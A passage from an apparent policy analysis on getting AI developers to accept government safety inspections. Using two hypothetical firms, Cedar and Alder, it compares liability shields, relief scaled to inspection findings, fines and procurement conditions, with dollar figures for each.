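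Legislators could also tie the amount of relief to what inspectors find. Suppose a developer lost the whole shield after a damaging finding. Joining under the thorough inspection would then leave Cedar $150 million worse off, so it would have even more reason to stay out. Under the light audit, Cedar would still gain $82 million by joining, because auditors would usually miss its problems. Scaling relief stops the government from protecting a company it knows to be dangerous, but it can't get that company to join, and it achieves little unless the inspection is thorough.

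Cedar would accept the thorough inspection under the original shield if the penalty for refusing exceeded $60 million a year, or $150 million a year if relief depended on the findings. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fines of $365 million a year would exceed both amounts. Fines that large make the scheme effectively compulsory, so Congress might as well require inspection explicitly.

The government could impose milder penalties through its spending, for instance by buying AI services only from developers that allow inspections. This would attract companies like Alder, which have little to hide and want the contracts. It would have less effect on a developer like Cedar if Cedar earned most of its income elsewhere or kept its most dangerous model for its own staff.
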